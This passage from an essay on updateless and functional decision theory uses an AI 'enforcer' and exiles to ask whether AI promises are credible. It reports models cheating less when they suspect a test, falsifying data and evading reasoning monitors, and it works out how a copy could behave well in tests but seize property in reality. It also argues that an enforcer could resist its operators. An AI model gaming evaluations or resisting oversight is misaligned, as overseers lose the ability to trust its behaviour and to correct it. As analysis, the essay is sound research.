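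This case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with waking in place of the ride and the leg in place of the fare. Yet many people who would pay the driver would keep the leg. Yudkowsky and Soares distrust intuitions that change when only the story does, but a critic can attribute the difference to gratitude. If the critic is right, the feeling that the enforcer ought to keep its promise may come from a moral debt to the exiles, which the enforcer's payoffs in the game don't include.

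### If the procedure had given a different answer

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no settled account of what would follow if a procedure gave an answer other than the one it mathematically must give. MacAskill argues that without such an account, FDT's recommendations are indeterminate, so it is not a new theory "so much as a promissory note".

Schwarz explains why the gap may be hard to fill. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if the procedure had answered "seize", the exiles would have resisted, and they would also have left. It is also unclear what else the enforcer should change when it imagines a different answer. Perhaps a procedure that robbed exiles would also mistreat prisoners who surrendered. If the enforcer has to imagine both changes together, it might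 spare the exiles because of how its procedure treats prisoners.

MacAskill thinks there is often no fact about whether two machines run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute the same thing if the foreign sign has the reverse meaning and different things if it has the usual one, and nothing in the machines themselves settles which meaning is right. The exiles' model of the enforcer will presumably run on different hardware and in different code, so there may be no fact about whether it runs the enforcer's procedure either. Bentham's Bulldog goes further and says that FDT gives no advice unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. Using ordinary probabilities and treating the enforcer's answer as evidence about the forecast would fix this, but it would turn FDT into updateless EDT, which advises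 against smoking in the smoking lesion case.

MacAskill also worries that FDT's advice can change abruptly. Suppose the exiles judge an enforcer only by which country built it. An FDT enforcer treats the link between their forecast and its choice as mere correlation, so it seizes their property. If the exiles gradually add detail to their method until it models how the enforcer reasons, at some point FDT's advice switches to keeping the guarantee, even if the forecasts are no more accurate. Demski answers that under any theory that maximises expected value, a small change can alter which option is best.

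Yudkowsky and Soares regard the missing account as a technical problem. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if some conjecture were false, and that people can often tell when someone is predicting them and adjust. Schwarz suggests supposing instead, "I am the kind of agent who seizes here". This is easier because such agents could exist, and he doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares avoid it.

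*Pragmatic FDT* gives a practical method that avoids impossible suppositions. The agent first finds the act that CDT recommends. It then looks for processes that match its own decision-making, using the ordinary tests programmers use to check whether two programs do the same job. Two calculators that differ only in their minus signs count as a match, because a simple relabelling turns one into the other. For each likely match, the agent works out the best policy, assuming its choice also determines what the matching process does, and weights the result by the probability that the match is real. It takes the CDT act unless one of these policies beats it.

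Suppose the enforcer thinks there is a 10% chance that the exiles' forecast matches its procedure, and that otherwise they would have left regardless of what it was going to do. A policy of keeping the guarantee is worth 100 either way. A policy of seizing is worth 0 if the match is real and 110 if it isn't, for an average of 99, so keeping the guarantee is slightly better. For this comparison, the enforcer needs only a rough estimate of how likely the match is, not a theory of impossible worlds.

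Demski calls the problem of impossible suppositions a "grave difficulty", but doesn't think FDT's rivals can avoid it. An AI that can prove facts about its own behaviour will have to reason about acts it knows it won't perform, whatever decision theory it uses. In the exile game, the difficulty arises only if the exiles study a copy or model of the enforcer, because updateless CDT is enough when they inspect the enforcer itself. Bomb is a problem for all the updateless theories, however they handle suppositions, because each recommends the policy that is best by the prior.

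### The rational act and the agent worth building

MacAskill suspects that the two sides are partly answering different questions. Checkmate decides who wins a chess game, but players do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early, than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, the standard that makes an act rational may differ from the best procedure for an agent to follow. MacAskill reads Yudkowsky and Soares as asking mainly which procedure would bring an agent the most utility over its lifetime. CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, so it seems odd to him to treat their theory as a rival to those two.

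He himself suggests applying CDT to everything, including acts, characters and rules. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can then be the right act even though the right character to have is a cooperative one, for instance because other people can tell what your character is.

By the same reasoning, a critic can call the enforcer's restraint irrational and still want an enforcer that shows restraint. Before the exiles decide, a ruler can build an enforcer that will keep the guarantee or one that will seize their property. If the exiles can tell which it is, the first brings the ruler 100 and the second brings nothing, so under CDT the ruler should build the first. Years later, when that enforcer leaves the property alone, the critic can say that it is giving up 10 for no good reason. The two judgments are consistent because the ruler and the enforcer face different choices at different times.

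Not everyone accepts the division. Bentham's Bulldog says that decision theories are about which choices are rational, and that how to program an AI is a separate subject. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, replies that decision theories are about what kind of agent to be. Part of this dispute is over a word, but some practical differences remain even with the division. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* objects that MacAskill's approach can't handle a counterfactual mugging nobody anticipated. Once the coin has landed tails, a disposition to pay no longer causes anything good, and neither does a disposition to show mercy once the contest between the two blocs is over.

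The agent worth building doesn't have to use FDT either. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. In the exile game, suppose the enforcer adds to its own payoff some fraction *w* of the exiles' payoff. Keeping the guarantee is then worth 100 + 100*w*, and seizing is still worth 110, so the enforcer keeps the guarantee if *w* is more than a tenth, even if the exiles can't predict its choice. But if seizing brought it an extra 200, it would have to care more than twice as much about the exiles as about itself. An FDT enforcer facing forecasts that are right 99 times in 100 would still keep the guarantee in that case, even if it didn't care about the exiles.

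MacAskill expects the question of what to program into an AI to have a messy answer that depends on the world and on the machine's computing power. Even some people who think FDT is on the right track have doubts about installing it as it stands. According to a contribution to *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct*, telling Anthropic's model Claude to follow exactly FDT would probably be "dangerously suboptimal". The contribution suggests instead explaining what a good decision theory should achieve, including handling subjunctive dependence correctly.

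A ruler who agreed with the critics would also have to consider what the enforcer believed. MacAskill remarks that some people do worse by utilitarian standards once they learn that utilitarianism is true. An enforcer that came to accept his account of rational action, and was free to act on it, would seize the exiles' property as soon as they left. To get the peaceful departure, the ruler would have to build an enforcer that rejected that account, could not act on it, or cared enough about the exiles to spare them anyway.

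## Whether the exiles can predict the enforcer

Whoever is right about rationality, an updateless enforcer has a reason to spare the exiles' property only if their decision to leave depended on whether it would seize that property. Otherwise it seizes the property, as it would if a drought had driven them out.

| How the exiles decide | How their departure relates to the enforcer's choice | What an updateless enforcer does |
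|---|---|---|
| They inspect its code or run a copy | Subjunctive dependence | Keeps the guarantee |
| They use its past rulings to work out how it reasons | Subjunctive dependence, through a rougher model | Keeps the guarantee if the model is accurate enough |
| They count the promises it has kept | Correlation only | Seizes if it has no later group to impress |
| They trust the text of a treaty, or simply hope | Neither | Seizes |
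| They have no choice | Neither | Seizes |

The exiles' prediction depends most clearly on the enforcer's decision when they run a copy of its program, tell the copy that they have left, and watch what it does. They don't have to understand the program, because the copy follows the same procedure that the enforcer will use later. Exiles who read the code instead must understand it well enough to predict the decision, but their prediction still depends on what that decision would be.

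Exiles who study past rulings may learn how the enforcer reasons, but those who only count kept promises do not, and an updateless enforcer can take advantage of them. Suppose each group's departure is worth 100 to the enforcer, and seizing a group's property adds 1 for each of nine small groups and 1,000 for a last group. If the last group will leave as long as the enforcer spared the other nine, a policy of sparing only the small groups is worth 9 × 100 + 1,100 = 2,000, while a policy of sparing everyone is worth 1,000. A perfect record may be good evidence about enforcers in general, but the last group would have seen the same record if this enforcer's policy had been to seize their property. Leskelä describes the general problem in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, where stakes rise over time and most agents would rather be honest while they are low, whatever they mean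 to do later.

The exiles can learn even less from a treaty's text, because the ruler would sign the same words whether or not the enforcer was going to honour them. The text matters if the ruler has built the enforcer to follow treaties and the exiles can check this, but then they are relying on their inspection of the enforcer. Exiles who leave merely hoping that it will honour the treaty have not predicted what it will do.

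Exiles who are forced to leave may still have some choice about how they do it. If they would wreck machines worth 15 to the enforcer on their way to the border whenever they foresaw a seizure, a policy of seizing would be worth 95, and the enforcer would do better to keep the guarantee. The defeated bloc in the earlier contest had no such power. It was protected because it would have shown mercy if it had won.

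The enforcer may not know how a particular group decided. When seizing would bring it only an extra 10, a one-in-ten chance that the exiles' forecast matched its procedure was enough to make it keep the guarantee. More generally, let m be the prior probability that a group forecasts its conduct correctly and acts on the forecast, and suppose that all other groups leave regardless. If seizing adds t to the enforcer's payoff, a policy of keeping the guarantee is worth 100 and a policy of seizing is worth (1 − m)(100 + t). Keeping is better when

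m > t/(100 + t).

When t is 100, half of the groups must check, and when t is 1,000, about 91 per cent must. If the enforcer can tell which exiles checked and which left in hope, it can rob the hopeful ones without deterring anyone else. Exiles who took the guarantee on trust therefore have a reason to hide that they didn't check.

### Exiles who left before the enforcer existed

Suppose the exiles leave in year 0 and the ruler switches on a new enforcer in year 10. Nobody could have inspected the enforcer or run a copy of it before they left. The exiles could have predicted its behavior only if they foresaw the kind of procedure it would run.

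The exiles could in principle predict the enforcer. If the ruler had published a plan for every future enforcer to choose the policy that is best by a stated prior, the exiles could have done that calculation themselves. The enforcer would do the same calculation ten years later, and the two would be related like the calculators on opposite sides of the globe. But exiles who only supposed that future machines would be wise or fair have not modelled any of the enforcer's calculation, so its answer could have been different without changing their decision.

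The exiles would also have to predict the ruler. By year 10 they have left, and a ruler who follows CDT will build whichever enforcer brings in the most from then on, which is one that seizes their property. A published plan protects the exiles only if something holds the ruler to it.

The exiles also cannot safely judge a future system by the current one. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test in which a model doing a browsing task comes across a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests for private information. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 per cent. Astra engaged in 27 per cent and never followed them. Anyone who had forecast Astra's conduct from Sol's would have expected much worse behaviour than Astra showed.

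### Ways to make an AI's promises credible

An enforcer that wants the exiles to leave peacefully has a reason to make its restraint easy to predict. Leskelä similarly defines commitment ability as the ability to get others to model your relevant future behaviour as you model it yourself. Leskelä considers how AI systems might make commitments to each other but says little about commitments to humans, who would probably find them harder to check. An ideal method would suit many kinds of promise, work for many designs of AI and use few resources relative to the value of the bargains it made possible, but no proposed method clearly does all three.

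Early writers on AI safety often imagined AIs reading each other's source code. Leskelä doubts that this would work for systems produced by large-scale training, which may be as messy and opaque as human brains and differ from one another much more than brains do. Later systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read, so the first very capable AIs could be worse at making commitments than their successors. But an AI could change something in the world before it made itself transparent. For example, the enforcer might set up a separate system to seize the exiles' land, then invite them to examine its own code, which would contain no plan to seize it.

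The exiles could instead rely on an arbitrator, an AI with far more computing power than the enforcer, to check whether the enforcer's promises were sincere. In Leskelä's proposal, the parties to a bargain build the arbitrator together so that none of them can secretly bias it. The arbitrator has to remain much more capable than every system it examines, which might take more resources than the bargains are worth. A dominant power would also have to tolerate a machine more capable than its own enforcer.

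Passing trust along a chain might take less effort. If the exiles know a neutral AI from long dealings, and it shares many components with the enforcer, it could vouch for the enforcer. Leskelä offers this only as a rough sketch, and the approach requires existing links of trust.

Simple machinery can make a commitment without anyone having to read the committed party's mind. Leskelä's examples include armies that mobilise troops at too great a cost to recall them, and the automatic nuclear retaliation systems that the Soviet Union presumably built. Such devices can't represent a complicated agreement and may respond badly to surprises, such as the strange weather that has contributed to mistaken near-launches. A clever agent might also arrange its surroundings so that the device never triggers.

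A ruler could instead hand the decision to an AI with different goals, much as a firm might appoint a manager to keep it in the market rather than to maximise its profits. An AI whose goal was to keep the exiles prosperous would have no incentive to rob them. But the exiles would then need to verify the AI's goals, which may be just as hard as verifying the ruler's.

Leskelä finds that promises are easier to make credible than threats, because the other party usually wants to help verify them. The target of a threat can refuse to listen. Exiles who would lose everything by misjudging the enforcer have a strong reason to examine it, provided they can understand what they find.

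### Why a weaker party may fail to model a stronger one

Leskelä remarks that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of all the connections in its brain, let alone what it will want in an hour. Even after years of work, researchers mostly can't predict the behavior of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Humans are far more intelligent than either animal, whereas the exiles would be trying to understand something more intelligent than they are.

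A more capable enforcer may think of things missing from the exiles' model. It might find a reading of the guarantee that nobody else has considered, and act on it. It can also hide its intentions, and it may know better than the exiles what they can check. Leskelä expects that judging an AI's honesty would have to rely partly on its origins and history, and on small inconsistencies it was not clever enough to cover up.

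The exiles' task is easier in one respect, because they only need to predict whether the enforcer will keep its guarantee. A beginner can confidently predict that a chess champion will win without being able to predict the champion's moves. Similarly, exiles who knew the enforcer's goals, decision theory and prior could work out that it would keep the guarantee in the simple exile game, without following all of its reasoning. Learning those three things would be harder, since the enforcer may have a reason to mislead them.

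### How current models answer Newcomb-like questions

Today's language models give some idea of how hard that would be. In 2024 Oesterheld and others published a dataset of Newcomb-like questions. Some of them test whether a model knows what each theory recommends, and others ask what the model itself favours. More capable models leaned more towards EDT. Anthropic found the same pattern in 2026 when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7, according to Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*

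A preference for EDT wouldn't protect the exiles, since an updateful EDT enforcer would still expropriate them. The relevant evidence is how models answer questions on which updateful and updateless theories recommend different choices. Emery Cooper, one of the dataset's creators, sorted 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. EDT, its updateless version and FDT all recommend the same answer on 13 of them, so an updateless leaning can't explain the model's answers to those. Only two of the 17 clearly distinguish updateful EDT from the updateless theories, which is too few to show how the model would treat the exiles.

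Cooper left out other questions that are poor guides to a model's own view. In an example from a comment under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant notices that Alice's program will produce an agent that follows CDT more than EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but someone who doesn't favour CDT could easily think a warning unnecessary.

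Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models went from always defecting at 0 per cent to always cooperating at 100, and most of the change came by 60 to 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100 per cent, often on the causal ground that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of runs at 80 per cent similarity, but in none at 100.

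The models that cooperated seem to have done so mostly out of self-interest. In their written reasoning, they regularly mentioned their own payoffs but rarely the total for both players. An updateless enforcer would have a similar motive for keeping the guarantee. But in this game neither player sees the other's move before choosing, so a model that cooperates with a copy of itself may still expropriate people it has watched leave.

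The experiments also show how easily an outside forecast could go wrong. Some models cooperated much less when the researchers described the same score in terms of differences rather than similarities. Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were pure noise. Models that read another model's reasoning tended to judge it highly similar to their own. So if exiles asked a friendly AI whether the enforcer reasons the way it does, the answer might be too reassuring.

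### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in power

Running a copy of the enforcer avoids many of these difficulties, but the copy may realise that it is in a test. An updateless policy can prescribe one act for when the exiles have left in a test and another for when they have left in reality. If the enforcer can always tell which situation it is in, the exiles' decision depends only on what it does in tests, so its best policy is to keep the guarantee in tests and seize the property in reality.

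Suppose the copy recognises a test with probability d and otherwise mistakes it for reality, and the exiles leave if the copy keeps the guarantee. The two-faced policy is worth 110d, while sincerely keeping the guarantee is worth 100, so the enforcer is sincere only if d is below about 0.909. With ten independent tests, the limit would rise to about 0.990. But if seizing were worth an extra 1,000 rather than 10, the limits would fall to 0.091 for one test and 0.787 for ten. Repeated tests also help less if the copy can recognise them all by the same flaw.

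An enforcer that couldn't distinguish tests from reality would be much safer. Even a CDT enforcer might then keep the guarantee, because for all it knows, it is the copy being tested, and its answer will cause the exiles to leave or stay. This assumes that the copy cares about the real enforcer's payoff.

Some current models behave differently when they believe they are in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two of Anthropic's models in an environment that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the comparison very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison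 uses one environment.

OpenAI uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. It takes the term from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move within it. Metagaming is harmless in itself, but a model needs it to get around monitoring or training safeguards.

The GPT-6 Astra system card describes a case in which this makes a good result hard to interpret. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence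 about Astra's alignment either way, given this awareness and the short time it had for testing.

Other evidence suggests that the improvement did not depend on the model suspecting a test. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its staff's coding work and had each model continue from the same point. Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed signs of suspecting an evaluation, the reduction was about 57 per cent. However, a model can suspect a test without writing that down, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did.

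Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked forbidden targets in simulated security exercises while often considering that its surroundings might be fake. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the exercises are weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the summary that Mowshowitz reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz infers that, unless something changes, future Astra models will always know when they are in a test. This forecast is based on a short trend, but if it is right, exiles will learn little from watching how a copy behaves.

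A dominant enforcer would also have better clues than these models do about whether it is being tested. Testers can easily tell a copy of it that the exiles have left, but it would be much harder for them to fake ten years of government, with armies that obey the enforcer's orders and an empty district it can inspect at any time.

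## Which beliefs and goals the policy is chosen from

An updateless enforcer follows the policy that is best by its prior, so exiles who knew exactly how it reasons would still need to know its prior to predict what it would do. In the contest between the two blocs, for example, an enforcer whose prior gave it a 90 per cent chance of winning would spare the losers, while one whose prior gave it a 95 per cent chance would expropriate them, even though both would be applying the same theory correctly.

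A prior can also contain possibilities that have little to do with the exiles. Designers who don't fully understand the world their enforcer will face have to give it a broad prior so that it can learn. Suppose this prior gives a 1 per cent chance to a world with no exiles, where a foreign power pays 10,000 to any enforcer that would rob exiles if it met some. The enforcer soon discovers that it is not in that world, but it still counts that world when it chooses its policy. Under its prior, keeping the guarantee is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99 and seizing is worth 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, so the enforcer seizes the exiles' property.

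Demski calls this the "lizard world" problem, after a story in which lizards reward agents for being updateful. In the discussion under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a commenter objected that ordinary agents have the same problem. Someone whose prior strongly favours a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples will never eat an apple. Demski accepted the comparison but thinks UDT has the problem "significantly worse". An ordinary enforcer stops counting the 10,000 once it knows the foreign power doesn't exist, whereas an updateless one keeps counting it. The commenter proposed using a reasonable prior, and here a small correction to the prior would be enough. If the enforcer gave the strange world a probability of 0.9 per cent, keeping the guarantee would be worth 99.1 and seizing would be worth 90. But as the commenter acknowledged, what makes a prior reasonable is an unsolved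 philosophical problem.

### Learning and holding steady

Martín Soto, who has discussed these questions at length with Demski, thinks that no design escapes such trouble entirely. An agent that lets its conduct depend on a fact can choose better when the fact matters, but other people can then influence it by predicting its response or arranging for it to learn the fact. The enforcer should respond to a flood, for example, but if it also responds to the news that the exiles have left, they will foresee the seizure and stay. Soto says in the discussion of Demski's post that you can either update and risk walking into traps, or refuse to update and remain "entrenched forever" in what you first believed.

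Yudkowsky thinks an updateless agent learns as much as any other but responds to news as its earlier self would have wanted it to in that situation, so it never has a reason to stay ignorant. He therefore objects to descriptions of such agents as afraid of information.

Soto agrees. The difficulty is that the enforcer must use its prior to decide which facts its conduct should depend on, before it knows which kinds of dependence others will exploit. It can't avoid this by learning everything first and then choosing which facts to use, because that choice would depend on what it had learned, and others could exploit that too. Agents with different priors will therefore choose to respond to different facts, and some will choose badly.

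Yudkowsky's reply shows that an updateless enforcer need not be ignorant, but it doesn't show that the enforcer's prior will lead it to use its knowledge well. Soto concludes that no general rule separates safe updates from unsafe ones, and would rather study the particular priors and environments of real agents. Another commenter does propose a general rule, which is to stay updateless about physical facts but update on mathematical ones. The enforcer would then not have to decide how much mathematics to forget. But a winning bloc that proved its algorithm had been bound to win would no longer have a reason to show mercy.

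### A possibility the prior left out

Demski and Garrabrant observe that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every possible situation. This is easy in theory, where the prior lists every way the world could be. A real agent is smaller than its world, so it has to think of new possibilities over time, and its earlier self didn't know enough to make all the decisions in advance.

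The mineral under the exiles' land didn't raise this difficulty, because the enforcer's prior gave such a find a nonzero probability. Suppose instead that the prior gave a probability of 1 to the exiles either prospering quietly or failing and coming home. Any third outcome then has a probability of 0, and ordinary updating can never increase that probability.

*Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, examines what an updateless agent should do in this position. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and sticks to its plan. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the outset if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It uses that prior to compare the policies consistent with what it has already done, and follows the best of them. The agent adds the new possibility to those it considers, but it does not update on what it has seen,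 so it still judges policies from the starting point.

They illustrate the idea with Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Alice's opponent can predict her perfectly and moves first. She gets 0 if the opponent swerves and she drives on, −1 if she swerves because the opponent didn't, and −10 if they crash. At first she knows only of normal opponents, who swerve if they predict she will never give way. So her best policy is to drive on whatever happens, and she is certain the opponent will swerve.

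The opponent drives straight at Alice, and it now occurs to her that some opponents might be crazy and never swerve. Let p be the probability of a crazy opponent that she now thinks she should have assumed at the start. A policy of never giving way is worth −10p, because it leads to a crash only with a crazy opponent. A policy of swerving when the opponent doesn't is worth −1, because a normal opponent would take advantage of it and a crazy one would drive on anyway. If p is greater than 1/10, the open-minded Alice swerves, while the closed-minded Alice drives on.

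### The settlement that might attack

The exile game has a similar version. After the exiles have gone, it occurs to the enforcer for the first time that their settlement might one day attack, which would cost it 2,000. Without their property they could not attack. Let a be the probability that the enforcer now thinks it should have given this at the outset. A policy of keeping the guarantee was then worth

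100 − 2,000a.

A policy of seizing was worth 0, because the exiles would have foreseen it and resisted at home. Keeping the guarantee was therefore the better policy only if a, the probability of an attack, was below 100/2,000, or 5 per cent. If the enforcer assigns an attack a higher probability than that, it concludes that it should never have made the promise, and it seizes the exiles' property.

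| Probability of an attack, by the revised prior | Value of a policy of keeping | Open-minded enforcer | Closed-minded enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | Keeps the guarantee | Keeps the guarantee |
| 4% | 20 | Keeps the guarantee | Keeps the guarantee |
| 6% | −20 | Seizes | Keeps the guarantee |
| 50% | −900 | Seizes | Keeps the guarantee |

At 4 per cent, the open-minded enforcer keeps the guarantee, which brings it 20 on average, although it could have 110 by seizing now that the exiles have left. It gives up 90 because it still judges policies from the standpoint it had before they left, so it is not simply using the new danger as an excuse. The closed-minded enforcer is more faithful, but it would keep a disastrous promise as readily as a harmless one. Its plan may also leave it without a usable action, as in Macé and colleagues' example of an agent that discovers that its plan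 requires something impossible.

Exiles who foresaw that the enforcer would change its mind would not have left. But they could not foresee this from its decision procedure and original prior alone, because they would also need to know what it would later think of.

They would also have to know how the enforcer assigns a probability to something it has only just thought of. One rule, the principle of indifference, is to treat possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to rank them. An enforcer using this rule would put the chance that the exiles attack at 50 per cent and seize their property. If it instead studied how exile settlements come to make war, and found that about 2 in 100 do, it would keep the guarantee. Macé and colleagues consider the second approach, which looks at what shapes the other party's behaviour, somewhat more realistic, but they leave the choice open.

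Another popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, requires an agent to preserve the ratios between its old probabilities. If the enforcer thought a settlement was three times as likely to prosper quietly as to fail, it should still think so after adding an attack to the possibilities it considers. Macé and colleagues cite philosophers who deny that the ratios should always be preserved, because the new possibility may affect the old comparison. For instance, a settlement that could attack would probably have to be prosperous. The rule also doesn't determine how much probability the attack should get, and the guarantee depends on that number.

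### Who could exploit an open mind

In the game of Chicken, an opponent can exploit Alice's willingness to reconsider. A normal opponent who knows she would swerve if she thought of crazy opponents has a reason to drive straight at her to make her think of them. She then swerves and gets −1, although the same opponent would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. But if she is closed-minded, she crashes into any opponent who really is crazy.

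Macé and colleagues also define a compromise agent, which is open-minded except where that would let others exploit it. In this game it never swerves. If Alice thinks she should have given crazy opponents a probability of 20 per cent, never swerving is worth −2 by her revised prior, while swerving is worth −1. So no policy is both the best by her revised prior and safe from exploitation. Macé and colleagues prefer the policy that is best by the revised prior and accept that others will sometimes exploit it. This seems right for Alice, because an agent that insists on never being exploited may lose more by doing so than it would lose to exploitation.

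The exiles may see it differently, since they are the ones who would suffer if someone manipulated the enforcer. A neighbouring state that wanted their settlement gone could publish a detailed war game in which the exiles attack. This would be no evidence that they intended to, but it might lead the enforcer to consider the possibility. If the enforcer then put the probability of an attack at 6 per cent, it would seize their property.

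A policy that responds to evidence would be safer than one that reacts to the idea alone. Suppose the enforcer has scouts who spot nine out of ten attacks in time for it to prevent them by seizing the property, and who never raise false alarms. If the exiles still leave, a policy of keeping the guarantee unless the scouts report an attack is worth 100 − 191a, where a is the probability the enforcer gives an attack at the outset. The enforcer would then keep its promise to peaceful exiles unless a was more than about 52 per cent. But the neighbouring state would now have a reason to fake an army for the scouts to find. This is Soto's trade-off again, since responding to evidence makes the policy more reliable but also lets outsiders trigger the seizure.

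An open-minded enforcer might choose to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think an agent would want this only for certain reasons. Staying open-minded might take too much computation, or might lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse. Other agents might also treat it differently, for instance because they find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate. The last reason could easily apply to the enforcer. If the exiles thought there was more than a 70 per cent chance that an open-minded enforcer would come up with a reason to rob them, they would resist and the enforcer would get nothing. Becoming closed-minded would then be worth 100 by the prior the enforcer had before the exiles left.

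Macé and colleagues worry that advanced AI systems may fix their policies too early, especially if they race to commit before their rivals. The exiles want the enforcer to settle on a policy before they leave, but if it hasn't yet thought of the main dangers, it may have to keep a promise that ruins it.

### Honouring the guarantee year after year

A guarantee with no end date gives the enforcer many occasions to reconsider. Demski describes a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega returns every week forever, citing the same coin toss each time. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid you $10,000 for each week in which it predicted that you would hand over the money on tails. By the hundredth week, you have given away a total of $10,000 for the sake of a world that never existed, and Demski suspects that you may feel like a fool.

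One commenter, however, saw nothing wrong with paying every week. Another would keep paying if the demand depended on a coin flip, but was inclined never to pay if it depended on a digit of pi, because a universe in which the digit was different would conflict with other things we know. A third thought the story was no different from a single demand for a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the story persuades only people who already share the intuition behind it, and now thinks the lizard world makes the point better.

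The third commenter is right about the arithmetic. Demski views an agent's policy as the result of a bargain between the possible worlds in its prior, and so treats repeated demands differently from a single one. The bargain might require the tails world to lose $100 so that the heads world can gain $10,000, without requiring this indefinitely. Demski therefore suggests paying only a limited number of times, or only some fraction of the time. Soto replies that this doesn't remove the trade-off, because in any particular week you must still choose whether to act on what you know. Demski sees no conflict between the two views, since an agent can act on what it knows in some weeks and not in others.

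Another participant in the same discussion argues that an agent can't both learn and forever give weight to a world it knows isn't real, because learning eventually requires it to act on its updated beliefs. Suppose the enforcer decides each year using the beliefs it held twenty years earlier. For the first twenty years after the exiles leave, those beliefs don't include their departure, so the enforcer still considers how its policy affects whether they leave, and it keeps the guarantee. After that, its beliefs include their departure, and it seizes their property. Exiles who understood this design would expect the guarantee to last only twenty years after they left.

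An updateless enforcer might also change its own decision procedure. One commenter argued that a later version of an agent may be linked to different things than the earlier version was. A programmer deciding what an AI should do thinks much like other people. If the AI makes the same decision a thousand years later, with a computer the size of Jupiter, it may think more like other superintelligences, and the programmer might not want it to take those new links into account. Demski answered by assuming that both decisions have the same links, which he admitted is a big assumption. In 2024 he knew of no theorem showing that UDT would preserve itself. He and two co-authors sketched basic results the following year, but these give the exiles little assurance about an enforcer that has governed for centuries.

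### Whose beliefs, and whose goals

The designers can't avoid these problems by simply giving the enforcer the ruler's own prior, because people can't write down their own priors. Demski uses this to argue against making an AI updateless about everything. Suppose its designers have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates and can't tell which is right, though the AI will be able to. They would want the AI to find out which is right and use it. An AI that was updateless about this question too would keep using a mixture of both.

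Suppose the two candidate priors in the exile game are a 2 per cent and a 12 per cent chance of attack. An even mixture gives 7 per cent, which makes keeping the guarantee worth −40, so the enforcer would seize the exiles' property. It would do so even after establishing that the ruler's real prior was 2 per cent, under which keeping the guarantee is worth 60.

Goals raise a similar problem. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* points out that UDT assumes an agent without indexical values, which are values that refer to "me", "here" or "now". People seem to have such values, and a ruler might pass them on to the enforcer. If the enforcer's goal is to maximise the current year's income, then in year 0 it wants the exiles to leave, but in year 5 it wants their property, because the income from their departure came in an earlier year and no longer counts. UDT can't use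 this goal, because UDT assigns values to whole histories of the world. The designers would have to replace it with something like total income over all years, which favours keeping the guarantee but may not be what the ruler wants in year 5.

Even a well-chosen goal protects the exiles only while it stays in place. If the operators, the officials who run the enforcer, can retrain or overrule it, the guarantee depends on them, and the enforcer's decision theory makes no difference because the operators make the last move. Operators who follow CDT will order a seizure for the same reason that a CDT enforcer would carry one out.

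The guarantee may be less reliable over a long period than it looks in any one year. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the operators will overrule it, it has a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty years and a 28 per cent chance of lasting twenty-five. Exiles who would lose everything if it failed within twenty-five years would do better to resist.

The reasoning that leads an updateless enforcer to protect the exiles can also lead it to resist its human operators, unless its goals give enough weight to obedience. If the exiles can foresee what it will do, a policy of refusing orders to seize their property is worth 100 to it, while a policy of obeying is worth 0.

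AI developers are trying to prevent that kind of resistance. In September 2026 Microsoft released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which ranks human control above a model's autonomy. The draft is meant to guide the development of future models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, describes it as a constitution of sorts in Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The company's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) counts a model as out of control if it undermines human oversight so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down.

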